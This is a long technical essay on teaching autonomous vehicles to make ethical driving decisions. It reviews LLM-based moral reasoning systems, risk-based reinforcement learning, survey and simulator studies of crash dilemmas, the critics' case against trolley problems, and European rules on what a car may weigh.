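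Voting makes the disagreement between theories explicit and treats it consistently, but someone outside the system still has to set each theory's credence, which determines how much it counts. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the designer set the credences or survey the people affected. They also wrote the scores, including the judgement that pushing the man is four times as bad as diverting the trolley.

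### A language model with five moral outlooks

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, replaced both the human data and the hand-written scores with a language model. Their system, AMULED, first trains an agent on its ordinary task. A program then describes each situation in text and prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the available actions from five outlooks: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. For each outlook, the model assigns every action a belief value for how good it is.

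The researchers combined the beliefs with a method from engineering, where several sensors may disagree about what is wrong with a machine. The method measures how much each outlook's beliefs differ from the others' using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Naphade and colleagues used to find dilemmas on which language models disagree. It gives less weight to an outlook that conflicts with the rest and adjusts for how uncertain each one is. It then applies Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence. When each outlook divides its belief among single actions, the rule multiplies the beliefs for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1.

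Dempster's rule can turn mild preferences into near certainty when they agree. Suppose all five outlooks give 0.6 to staying in lane, 0.3 to moving left and 0.1 to moving right. Averaging would leave the belief in staying at 0.6. Dempster's rule multiplies the five values for each action, which gives 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 for staying, 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002 for moving left and almost nothing for moving right. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.97, 0.03 and 0.00.

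That makes sense for five independent sensors, because each adds new evidence. But the five outlooks come from one language model, so if it misreads the scene, the rule may count the same mistake five times. Reducing the weight of an outlier is also questionable when the aim is to represent moral disagreement. If only care ethics favours helping a trapped person, the method gives that outlook less weight, as it would a faulty sensor.

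The combined belief in an action becomes part of its reward:

reward = combined belief − λ × KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

The second term penalises the agent for moving away from the policy it learned for its ordinary task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This term replaces the original driving reward during the second stage of training, so the agent must keep its driving skills mainly by staying close to its old behaviour.

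The driving task has the same name and basic design as Wu and Lin's rescue task. The agent avoids other cars on a five-lane road where some grandmothers are trapped, and it "rescues" one by driving in her lane. It never has to stop, check that the road is clear or get anyone into the car.

Dubey and colleagues compared AMULED with three other agents. The first learned only to drive and avoided collisions well. The second received a hand-set reward of 400 for each rescue and 20 for staying in its lane. It rescued the most people but changed lanes and collided excessively. The third learned from simulated human feedback and averaged about 10 rescues and 4 collisions. AMULED rescued more people than the agent trained on feedback. It rescued fewer than the agent with the hand-set reward but drove much better, though it still collided more often than the agent trained only to drive.

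The hand-set reward is a weak baseline. If a collision subtracts 20 points, as in Wu and Lin's version, one rescue makes up for 20 collisions, so an agent can increase its total reward by crashing in order to rescue people. Dubey and colleagues are right that such numbers are hard to choose in complex tasks, but they would have made a stronger case by trying several values. In their simpler task, where a robot crosses a room to fetch milk, the hand-set reward worked best.

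The outlooks also produced results that their names wouldn't predict. In the driving task, the agent tended towards inaction under the consequentialist outlook alone and rescued fewer people than under the others, although a consequentialist would normally want more rescues. In the milk task, the robot should comfort crying babies on its way and avoid disturbing sleeping ones. When the researchers asked the model to act as a moral agent without naming an outlook, the robot passed through more sleeping babies and fewer crying ones. How the model interprets a prompt therefore matters at least as much as the theory named in it.

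GPT-4o-mini sometimes made spatial mistakes in the milk task. It identified a sleeping baby to the right and judged that disturbing the baby would be wrong, but still chose to go right because that led towards the milk. Going up would have brought the robot just as close without disturbing anyone. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. Dubey and colleagues describe these errors only for the milk task, but a driver also needs to connect a moral judgement with a direction.

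They advise using AMULED for routine, low-stakes activities, such as those of a kitchen assistant, and call for further research and rigorous testing before anyone applies it to high-stakes decisions. They also concede that their choice of the five outlooks is partly subjective. That choice affects the result, because adding a sixth outlook similar to care ethics would give the concerns of care ethics more influence.

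### Retrieving past cases for a language-model driver

A language model can also drive the car directly, so no separate agent needs to be trained. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a library of 135 earlier cases to consult. Each case contains a traffic scene, the moral principles that apply, the reasoning and the action taken.

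The principles come from Confucian thought. A language model extracted keywords from 131 classical texts, producing a list of 40 ranked by how often it had identified each one. The researchers merged similar keywords and dropped those with little bearing on driving, which left ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and courage. An author with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy made the final check. The scenes come from a highway simulator, although the paper calls the cases "historical". A language model chose the principles for each scene and wrote the reasoning and the action. People then corrected or removed poor cases.

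At each step, CPW-Drive finds the three cases whose traffic most resembles the current scene. It compares the surrounding vehicles' current positions and their projected positions one second later at their current speeds, giving the current positions 70 per cent of the weight. When two scenes are overlaid, a vehicle from each gets a similarity of 0.78 if they are in the same lane and 5 metres apart, while two that are level but one lane apart get 0.10. CPW-Drive gives the three cases to the language model, which selects whether to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or carry on.

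Bi and colleagues made 200 runs in each of three traffic settings and counted a run as a success if the car completed 30 one-second steps without a collision. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Four lanes | Five lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |
| No cases | 84.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
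| Cases chosen by similar wording | 84.5% | 74.5% | 61.0% |
| Cases without moral principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Principles in the prompt, no cases | 92.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Cases without principles, plus instructions to be cautious | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Best of three earlier systems | 85.0% | 63.5% | 47.0% |

The principles seem to help. Across the three settings, the full system succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than the version without them, a gap that chance would not easily explain with this many runs. General caution can't account for the whole gain, because the cautious version did much worse in the densest traffic. But listing the ten principles in the prompt worked nearly as well as retrieving cases that apply them, and the remaining difference of 1 to 4 points could be chance. The cases appear to make the driving less cautious, since the car drove faster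 with them than with the list alone.

None of this tests the car on a moral dilemma. The road contains only vehicles, and success means avoiding a crash, which any driver would want, whatever their moral theory. In one published example, the car is about 43 metres behind a slowing vehicle, and the model cites six principles, including empathy and righteousness, to justify staying in lane. An ordinarily cautious driver would do the same. An automated scorer rated the model's answers 4.40 out of 5 for Confucian values, but the prompt had asked for Confucian reasoning, so the score may mostly reflect how well the model followed that request.

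The system is also far too slow for real traffic. Bi and colleagues report that it takes about 20 seconds on average to make a decision, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 400 metres in that time. The simulator waits for each decision, so the delay never causes a crash in the results.

### Putting a number on ethical risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, need neither labelled dilemmas nor a language model. Their agent, EthicAR, learns from ethical risk, which is the probability P of a collision multiplied by the severity H of the harm it would do:

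R = P × H

They calculate this for each moment of the car's planned path and keep the highest value. They do so separately for the people in the car and for the other road user.

To find P, a program first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap if both followed their most likely paths. If they wouldn't, P is zero. If they would, P depends on D, the distance between the car and the other's expected position, measured relative to how uncertain that position is:

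P = exp(−D²/2)

This gives a probability of 0.61 when D is 1 and about 0.14 when D is 2. The initial check saves computing time but ignores near misses. If a cyclist's most likely path clears the car by ten centimetres, the formula puts the risk at zero, even though the cyclist could wobble off that path.

Harm depends on Δv, the change in speed that a collision would cause:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(4.457 − 0.177 × Δv − c))

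The constant c adjusts for collisions from the side or rear. The lighter party experiences most of the change in speed, because Δv is the relative speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, as in the invented crash. If speeds are in metres per second and c is zero, Δv is 13.2 for the pedestrian and 0.7 for the people in the car, so H is 0.11 and 0.013. If the probability of a collision is 0.2, the ethical risk is about 0.022 for the pedestrian and 0.003 for the car's occupants. Slowing to 30 km/h would cut the pedestrian's H to 0.045.

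The formula makes debatable assumptions about harm. Li and Okhrin list one set of coefficients for everyone, so a pedestrian counts as more vulnerable than a driver only because a pedestrian weighs less than a car, and the formula doesn't account for seat belts or airbags. It also gives a harm of 0.011 when Δv is zero. It distinguishes a child from an adult only by weight, which fits the German ethics commission's rule on age.

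### Deciding how to share the risk

Once every road user has a risk score, EthicAR compares paths by adding three costs, each based on a principle from a planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published in 2023. The Bayes cost measures the average risk across all road users. The equality cost measures the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The maximin cost measures the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

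These principles can disagree in everyday driving. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist on either of two paths:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Risk to the car's occupants | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average risk | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Difference in risk | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Path A has the lower average risk, but path B spreads the risk evenly. If the worst possible harm is the same on both and the principles have equal weights, path B wins. Path B is safer for the cyclist, but a utilitarian would object to its higher total risk.

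Li and Okhrin give all three principles a weight of 3.33, but this doesn't give them equal influence, because risk is harm multiplied by a probability and is therefore usually smaller than harm. The worst-harm term will tend to dominate the sum unless the designers scale it down. Li and Okhrin include an exponent for this term but don't report its value.

They could have subtracted the total cost from the driving reward, but they use it as a constraint. The agent maximises its ordinary reward J, while the expected sum of its costs D_ethics has to stay at or below a limit η. Training achieves this by maximising

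J − λ(D_ethics − η)

and adjusting λ as it goes. When the costs exceed the limit, λ rises and risky driving becomes more expensive. When they are below it, λ falls, though never below zero. Designers therefore don't have to guess the right size for a penalty, but they do have to choose the limit. Li and Okhrin tried 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. These are sums of weighted costs over time, so nobody can read them as an acceptable number of injuries.

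The ordinary reward also contains moral choices. The agent gains 25 points for reaching the destination, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for driving off the road.

### Replaying rare dangerous moments

Most driving is uneventful, so the ethical cost is close to zero almost all the time. An agent that learns from a random sample of its past experience will seldom see the moments when that cost is significant. EthicAR uses prioritised experience replay, which stores past moments and draws more often on those where the agent's predictions were furthest off. Each moment's priority combines the agent's errors in predicting reward and ethical cost, and the balance between the two shifts during training.

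Suppose the memory holds 990 routine moments with a priority of 0.1 and 10 dangerous ones with a priority of 2. Random sampling would draw a dangerous moment 1 per cent of the time. Sampling in proportion to priority would raise this to 20/119, or about 17 per cent. A correction then reduces the influence of each frequently drawn moment, so that the agent doesn't learn to act as if danger were common.

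Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings of real traffic in six American cities, and tested it on 75 others. They assumed perfect perception, so the agent always knew where everyone was. They compared it with versions that lacked one component and with an agent trained only on the ordinary reward. At the strictest limit, the average risks were:

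| Agent | Risk to the car's occupants | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward, no constraint | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| EthicAR without memory of earlier observations | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| EthicAR without prioritised replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR, counting only risk to its occupants | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR | 0.029 | 0.071 |

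EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with the ordinary agent. Removing prioritised replay more than doubled that risk, from 0.071 to 0.165. With the loosest limit, removing it raised the risk less, from 0.099 to 0.134, perhaps because an agent needs fewer examples of danger to meet an easier limit. Only the full version stayed within its limit during training.

In one scene, the agent's car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The ordinary agent and the versions without replay or memory squeeze past with very little room. EthicAR stays behind the cyclist. In another scene, a car merges from a side road without giving way. The ordinary agent and the version without replay hit it, while EthicAR lets it in despite having priority.

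Li and Okhrin also conclude that considering others makes the car's own occupants safer, because EthicAR exposed its occupants to less risk than the "selfish" version did. This held at two of the three limits, but at the loosest one the selfish version had the lower occupant risk (0.025 against 0.031). There is also a simpler explanation than cooperation for EthicAR's lower risk at the other two. The agent only has to stay within the limit, and the selfish version counts fewer kinds of cost, so it can probably meet the same limit with less careful driving.

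Li and Okhrin measure success with the same formula that the agent learned to satisfy, so any gap in the formula, such as in how it treats near misses, also affects the results. An independent measure gives the results some support, since EthicAR rarely combined a high risk to others with less than two seconds to a possible collision, whereas the ordinary agent often did. A count of collisions across all 75 test scenes would be more convincing, but they don't give one.

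The treatment of pedestrians and cyclists is the least realistic part. A neural network predicts where other vehicles will go, but the risk calculation uses the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took in the recording, with random noise added. The calculation therefore includes roughly when a pedestrian will step into the road. The trained agent doesn't need this information to drive, because the calculation is used only to train and score it. But the recorded paths also don't include how a pedestrian would react to a car that behaves differently from the one in the recording. Li and Okhrin name predictions for pedestrians and cyclists as the next step, though these wouldn't settle whether such results hold on a real road.

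### Learning a policy or scoring each path

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner uses the same idea of risk without any learning. As Li and Okhrin describe it, the planner generates candidate paths and selects the one with the best score. The score combines total risk, protection of the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a bound on personal risk, and regional guidelines determine the weights.

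EthicAR keeps the first three and drops responsibility and the bound on personal risk. Without responsibility, a pedestrian who runs across a motorway counts the same as one on a zebra crossing. Some people would welcome that because they think carelessness shouldn't be punished with death, but others would find it unfair to shift risk from that pedestrian onto a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. Without a bound on personal risk, EthicAR can also accept a high risk to one person if the total cost stays within the limit, although the equality and maximin terms discourage this.

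Such a planner is easier to inspect, because engineers can see the score of every path it rejected and change a weight without retraining. Li and Okhrin object that these planners often need careful tuning and depend on predefined policies. Their own method also needs weights, a limit and a set of principles, but training builds these into a network, where they are harder to check or change. But a trained agent can take account of what happens after the current path ends, and so slow down before a dangerous situation develops. Li and Okhrin didn't run the two systems on the same scenes, so there is no direct evidence that the learned policy drives more ethically than the planner whose principles it borrows.

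## What carries over to real driving

No published study appears to have put a policy trained on moral dilemmas in control of a real vehicle. The nearest tests used values that engineers had set by hand rather than values learned from labelled dilemmas. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, ran a speed controller in an experimental car as it approached a pedestrian crosswalk on a closed course. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a ranked set of driving rules that they use on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Mbrice and colleagues leave open how well their 200 crash scenarios predict a car's behaviour in practice.

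To act on a moral judgement, a car has to rank the possible outcomes, recognise the situation it is in, turn the judgement into steering and braking, do all this in time, and allow for uncertainty. Researchers can test each of these abilities separately, so the evidence on transfer is fragmented.

### Ranking the outcomes

Training on text or in simulation mainly teaches an agent to rank outcomes. Mbrice and colleagues' directly trained network picked the path with the fewest pedestrians about 90 per cent of the time in its best result. Training has also changed how language models judge written dilemmas, though the changes carried over unevenly to other text tasks.

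We still need a test of whether an agent's ranking of options stays the same when the format changes. A researcher could present the same 40 crashes as paragraphs, lists of numbers and simulated scenes, then count how often an agent ranks the options the same way in all three. GPT-4o-mini sometimes moved against its own moral verdict in Dubey and colleagues' simulation, which gives some reason to expect that rankings will sometimes differ between formats.

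### Recognising the situation

Dilemma datasets give the agent the facts, and even Li and Okhrin's driving agent, EthicAR, was always given everyone's location. A real car has to work this out from cameras and other sensors.

Suppose a detector finds each pedestrian with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. In the invented crash, with two people ahead, one on the left and three on the right, it finds all six only 74 per cent of the time. Many errors are harmless, since missing one of the three people on the right doesn't change which group is smallest. But about one time in ten, the left-hand group no longer looks like the only smallest group, usually because the detector has missed one of the two people ahead. Real errors are often worse, because people at a bus stop hide one another and the detector may miss several at once.

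The car also has to recognise that it is in a dilemma. Mbrice and colleagues' network is supposed to take over only when braking can't prevent a collision. Suppose that one emergency in a million is a forced choice, and that the car mistakes one in 10,000 of the others for one. It would then take over by mistake about 100 times for each time it was right. The researchers prevented the network from choosing to brake, so if it fully replaced the ordinary driving system, a false alarm could turn a routine stop into a crash. The 200 test scenarios are all unavoidable crashes, so the test can't measure the rate of false alarms.

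### Steering and braking

A car can't directly carry out a label such as "swerve left". It has to set its steering angle and brake pressure many times a second, and because its tyres have limited grip, hard steering leaves less for braking.

This can change which action is better. Suppose the car in the invented crash can slow to 30 km/h before impact if it stays in its lane, but hits the person on the left at 50 km/h if it swerves. EthicAR's injury formula gives a pedestrian a harm score of about 0.045 at 30 km/h and 0.11 at 50 km/h. Hitting two people at 30 km/h gives a total of 0.09, so staying in the lane does less total harm even though the car hits more people. A dataset that records only where people are standing would still label the crash "swerve left".

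Thornton's steering controller uses model predictive control, in which the car repeatedly predicts where different steering inputs would take it and carries out the first step of the best plan. In one experiment, an obstacle blocked a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and the controller had to balance following its path, avoiding the obstacle and obeying traffic law. Thornton treated deontological duties as rules and consequences as costs, and drew on virtue ethics to help set the weights.

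A policy trained on dilemmas could supply such a controller with a target path. Researchers would then need to check that the car carries out the policy's choice. A car that swerves too late might end up between the two groups and injure people in both, an outcome that a three-option dataset doesn't include.

### Deciding in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and that it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The result depends on how long it takes to start braking:

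| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 2.8 m | Stops 3.4 m short |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 m | 11 km/h |
| 1.0 second | 13.9 m | 37 km/h |

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, nobody has to choose between victims, but a slower system would create that dilemma.

The moral choice needn't take long, since Mbrice and colleagues' network is small enough for a computer to run in far less than a millisecond. With a network that small, most of the delay would come from detecting people, predicting their movements and operating the brakes. Bi and colleagues' system, which uses a language model, took about 20 seconds per decision. Developers would need to measure the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the response of the wheels, with the moral component running.

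### When uncertainty reverses the label

Most crash dilemmas state who will be hit on each path. If staying in lane hits two people and swerving hits one, the utilitarian label is "swerve". Now suppose the two people ahead have seen the car and will probably jump clear, while the person on the left is facing away:

| Action | People in the path | Chance of hitting them | Expected number hit |
|---|---|---|---|
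| Stay in lane | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Swerve | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Staying is now better, so the label has reversed although the people and the moral theory are the same. An agent trained on the version where the outcomes are certain would swerve and cause more expected harm.

The answer also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Staying is better only while the chance that it hits the two people is below 45 per cent. If the prediction module gives a 40 per cent chance in situations where people get hit half the time, the car will choose the wrong action. Prediction modules therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 40 per cent should happen about 40 per cent of the time.

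If the outcomes of a crash are certain, the label "swerve" also shows only that hitting two people is worse than hitting one, not how much worse. The car needs to know how much worse when the outcomes are uncertain. With the probabilities in the table, swerving is better if hitting two people is more than 2.25 times as bad as hitting one, and staying is better if it is less. The original label is consistent with either case. To handle risk, researchers would have to ask people about cases with stated probabilities, or assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of people hit.

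Even this assumes that the car should minimise expected harm. Under a rule based only on the worst possible result, the car would still swerve, because it might hit two people if it stayed in its lane. Many people seem to prefer another rule. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a survey in which participants wanted a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this would do the most good.

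Thornton's crosswalk controller is evidence that a real car can act on an estimated probability, in this case the probability that a pedestrian will cross. EthicAR does something similar for collisions, though only in simulation. Neither system used training on labelled dilemmas to choose between two groups of victims.

### What people choose in surveys and at the wheel

If people make different choices when they have to react quickly, researchers have to decide which choices to use as labels. For *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 406 people in November 2021. Each person judged eight crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. They could have the car continue, have it swerve, sparing the pedestrians but endangering the passengers, or state no preference. About half had 15 seconds to answer, and the rest had no time limit.

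| Time allowed | Swerve | Continue | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 64.4% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Unlimited | 60.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |

Almost one answer in five was "no preference". The Moral Machine would have recorded a choice in each of these cases, so an agent trained on its data could not learn to distinguish real preferences from forced guesses.

The researchers conclude that time pressure made people more likely to swerve, but the evidence is weak. The effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). They also left out 90 cases in which people ran out of time. If none of those people would have chosen to swerve, the share swerving under time pressure would fall to 60.7 per cent, and the difference would disappear. The 15-second limit was also long compared with a crash, and close to the 15.5 seconds people took on average in the pretest, which had no limit.

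The number of people and the traffic light made a much bigger difference. When there were more pedestrians than passengers and the car had a red light, 81 per cent of answers favoured swerving, compared with 46 per cent when there were fewer pedestrians than passengers and the car had a green light. The respondent's point of view made no clear difference, although an earlier virtual-reality study had found that it did. The researchers suggest that still pictures may not draw people into the situation as virtual reality does.

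*Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, 2019) compared what people did in a driving simulator with what they later called ethical. Sixteen licensed drivers each sat in a full-sized car surrounded by screens. After at least ten uneventful minutes, a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and into the driver's lane, and the brakes failed at the same moment. The driver could hit the truck, swerve right into barriers or swerve left into the bus.

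Afterwards, the drivers watched a video of the scene and named the most ethical response. The published totals are enough to work out how individual drivers' actions and answers compared:

| | Later chose an action that spares the bus | Later chose an action that hits the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Spared the bus at the wheel | 5 | 2 |
| Steered towards the bus at the wheel | 6 | 3 |

Only half the drivers had done what they later called most ethical. When asked afterwards, eleven chose an action that spares the bus, but only seven had spared it when driving. This difference could be due to chance. Of the eight drivers whose answer differed from their action, six changed in favour of the bus and two against it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 29 per cent of the time.

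It's also doubtful that the drivers made a moral choice at the wheel. None of them described the event as forcing an ethical decision, and Pradhan and colleagues aren't sure the drivers noticed the bus. Nine steered left, possibly as a reflex to avoid the truck. The coding is another problem. Four drivers said braking was the most ethical response, and the researchers counted this as sparing the bus, although the brakes had failed in the simulator.

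Earlier simulator studies cited by Pradhan and colleagues found that drivers mostly made utilitarian choices. Those results needn't conflict with this one, since drivers can only apply a principle to a choice they have noticed. Labels taken from records of emergency manoeuvres therefore measure reflexes as well as values. A considered answer is a better label for programming a car in advance, as Awad and colleagues argue, but it shouldn't be presented as a prediction of how people drive.

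### The dispute over whether crash dilemmas matter

Several critics think that crash dilemmas are the wrong material for training a car. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects that a self-driving car makes a series of choices with incomplete information, while someone facing a trolley problem knows all the facts and makes one choice. Roff expects engineers to model the car's choices as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the car updates its beliefs about its surroundings with each observation and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time.

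Suppose a car puts the chance that a person at the kerb will cross at 20 per cent. The person then looks up the road and leans forward. If 70 per cent of people who are about to cross do this, and 20 per cent of people who aren't, the updated probability is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 0.47

The car may decide to slow down, then decide again a moment later with new evidence. Thornton's crosswalk controller works this way. There may be no single moment at which it faces a dilemma, because its decisions at 20 and 47 per cent affect whether one arises.

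Roff also argues that a learning system would have to practise trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times, and that someone would first have to specify the right answer, which can't be derived mathematically if people don't know it. This is a strong objection to learning from rewards alone. It is weaker against a planner that scores each path with a formula, because the planner needs no practice, but someone still has to choose the formula.

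Other critics object to the cases themselves. The abstract of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls arguments from such cases too contrived to be of practical use and rejects them as a basis for engineering or policy. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* adds that trolley cases treat a political and legal problem as a purely moral one. Even Frank and colleagues, who used crash dilemmas in their experiments, accept that such dilemmas largely exaggerate the moral decisions cars will face. They recommend studying questions such as how aggressively a car should overtake.

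De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, propose testing ordinary driving behaviour instead of dilemmas. We presume that a person who passes a driving test has enough common sense to behave ethically in new situations, but they argue that automated vehicles probably shouldn't get the same benefit of the doubt. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, they want cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. These criteria are easier to test than a decision about whom to hit, but they can also conflict. Braking early for every person at a kerb is safe, but it may be neither comfortable nor reasonable.

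Ordinary driving has moral trade-offs of its own. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes emergency braking, following distance and the way a car passes cyclists as moral choices about risk that are more serious than occasional dilemmas. Speed is one example. Suppose a fleet passes a school a million times, and a child steps out 15 metres ahead on ten of those trips. With the same brakes as before and half a second before braking starts, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 9 metres. At 50 km/h, it hits the child at about 32 km/h. Driving the last 100 metres at the lower speed takes 4.8 seconds longer, or about 1,300 hours over the million trips. Although no car ever chooses between two victims, the fleet's operator has to weigh ten injured children against 1,300 hours of added travel time.

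A car can also make itself safer by making others less safe. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk from the point of view of any road user. It reports that the risk to others generally differs from the risk to the car, so a planner that considers only its own car's risk may increase the risk to others.

Strict obedience to traffic rules doesn't remove these choices. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks show why the order of the rules matters. Suppose "don't hit anyone" comes first, "don't cross the centre line" second and "keep moving" third. A car behind a broken-down van will wait indefinitely, because crossing the centre line to pass would break a more important rule than waiting does. If the last two rules change places, the car will pass the van when the road is clear. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated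 Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a supervising layer that makes the car replan when its path no longer fits the reasons people would give for driving that way. The paper tests it only in simulation.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends crash dilemmas against four objections, including that they will never happen and that they differ morally from real driving. Risk calculations offer one way to support this defence. A planner that compares a small risk to a cyclist with a larger risk to its passengers must weight each person's injury, and simple dilemmas can test views about what those weights should be.

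A manufacturer also cannot avoid the question by programming the car only to brake. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* that only braking is itself a policy. They ask whether people would accept it if the car hit a child when it could have swerved into a wall.

The critics are right about training data, though. A car also needs probabilities and a way to decide how much delay is worth accepting for safety, and the usual crash datasets provide neither.

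### How often a car has to choose between victims

Robinson and colleagues call forced choices rare but not impossible. Crash records are a poor way to find out how rare they are, because drivers may not report having faced one. Pradhan and colleagues deliberately put 16 drivers into a forced choice, and none of them described it as one, so an investigator who relied on interviews would have counted no dilemmas in those 16 crashes.

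The logs of a self-driving car could be more useful if they included the paths the car rejected and the injuries it predicted on each. An operator could then search them for forced choices, moments when every path was likely to hurt someone. Even if the operator found none in 100 million miles, there could still be many across the country each year. When an event doesn't occur in n miles, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which here is one forced choice every 33 million miles. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so that rate would mean about 90,000 forced choices a year, far more than the 33,000 annual US road deaths cited in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*.

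Simulation lets developers study rare events without waiting for them. They can take a recorded drive, add a hazard or change a road user's speed, and run the car's software on the altered scene. To estimate how often the car would crash in real traffic, they make the hazard common in the simulation and then adjust the result to reflect its true frequency.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 passes. Developers can make this happen in every second simulated pass instead. If the car hits the pedestrian in 4 per cent of those cases, they will see a collision about once in 50 passes. They can then estimate the real risk by multiplying the real rate by the share of cases that end in a collision, which gives 0.0001 × 0.04, or four collisions per million passes. If they simulated the pedestrian at the real rate, they would need an average of 250,000 passes to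 see one collision.

The correction requires knowing how often the hazard occurs in real driving. Developers can measure this for pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, but nobody has a reliable figure for forced choices. A simulation can therefore show what a car does in a dilemma, but not how many people its choice would affect each year. The result also depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians behave. If they never jump out of the way, the simulator will produce too many unavoidable crashes.

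### What a car may take into account

The German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by personal features covers age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Robinson and colleagues describe two further limits. Programmers should not deliberately decide that one life matters more than another, and a car should not sacrifice people who aren't involved. The commission says it may be justifiable to program a car to reduce the number of injuries in general.

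These rules limit which labels developers could use. They would have to discard any part of a Moral Machine answer that depends on age, sex or social status. Counting people may be acceptable, but the utilitarian answer to the invented crash is to swerve into the person on the left to save two others, and the rule about uninvolved people could prohibit that if that person has nothing to do with the emergency. Robinson and colleagues point out that the rule leaves unclear whether someone on the pavement is involved from the start or becomes involved only through the decision to swerve.

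Governments have since made part of this binding. Germany wrote the ban on weighing personal characteristics into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also forbid a vehicle to put the protection of its occupants above that of people outside it. A car trained to always protect its passengers first would conflict with the EU rule, even if it were popular with buyers.

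An expert report for the European Commission recommends handling dilemmas through shared ethical principles and a fair distribution of risk. By default, it considers a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable if the car followed the relevant ethical and legal principles throughout the events that led to the crash. This shifts attention from the final swerve to the seconds before it, including whether the car was going too fast. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp designed the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) in line with the report's 20 recommendations.

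The report also recommends reducing the extra danger that cyclists, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users face. Robinson and colleagues want to limit this to normal driving, because applying it in an unavoidable crash would penalise people for choosing a safer form of transport. That boundary may be hard to maintain, because a car that gives cyclists more room during normal driving has already affected who is in danger if something goes wrong.

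Removing age from the training data won't guarantee that age has no effect on a car's choices. A network that receives camera images can infer age from height or clothing, and a jointly trained system may use that inference without anyone noticing. Developers could test for this by replacing an adult with a child in an otherwise identical scene and checking whether the car's choice changes. Injury formulas need the same scrutiny. EthicAR's formula uses body weight, which might count as physical constitution. A lawyer could defend this as a prediction of injury rather than a judgement about whose life matters more, but a court might not agree.

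### Tests from text to test track

A developer could first test the agent on held-out cases written as text or lists of numbers, since it is easy to run thousands of them. The set should include mirrored crashes, reordered options and pairs in which only the probabilities change, such as the case with chances of 0.4 and 0.9. An agent that passes has learned to rank outcomes and take risk into account. An agent that gives the same answer when a change in probabilities reverses the correct label is not worth connecting to a car.

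Next, the developer could replace the exact facts with the output of a real perception system running on recorded drives, where the agent's choices would not yet affect what happens. Comparing these choices with the ones the agent makes when given the true positions would show how many change because the perception system missed or misplaced people. The test should also include ordinary drives, because the developer needs them to measure how often the agent wrongly concludes that a crash is unavoidable.

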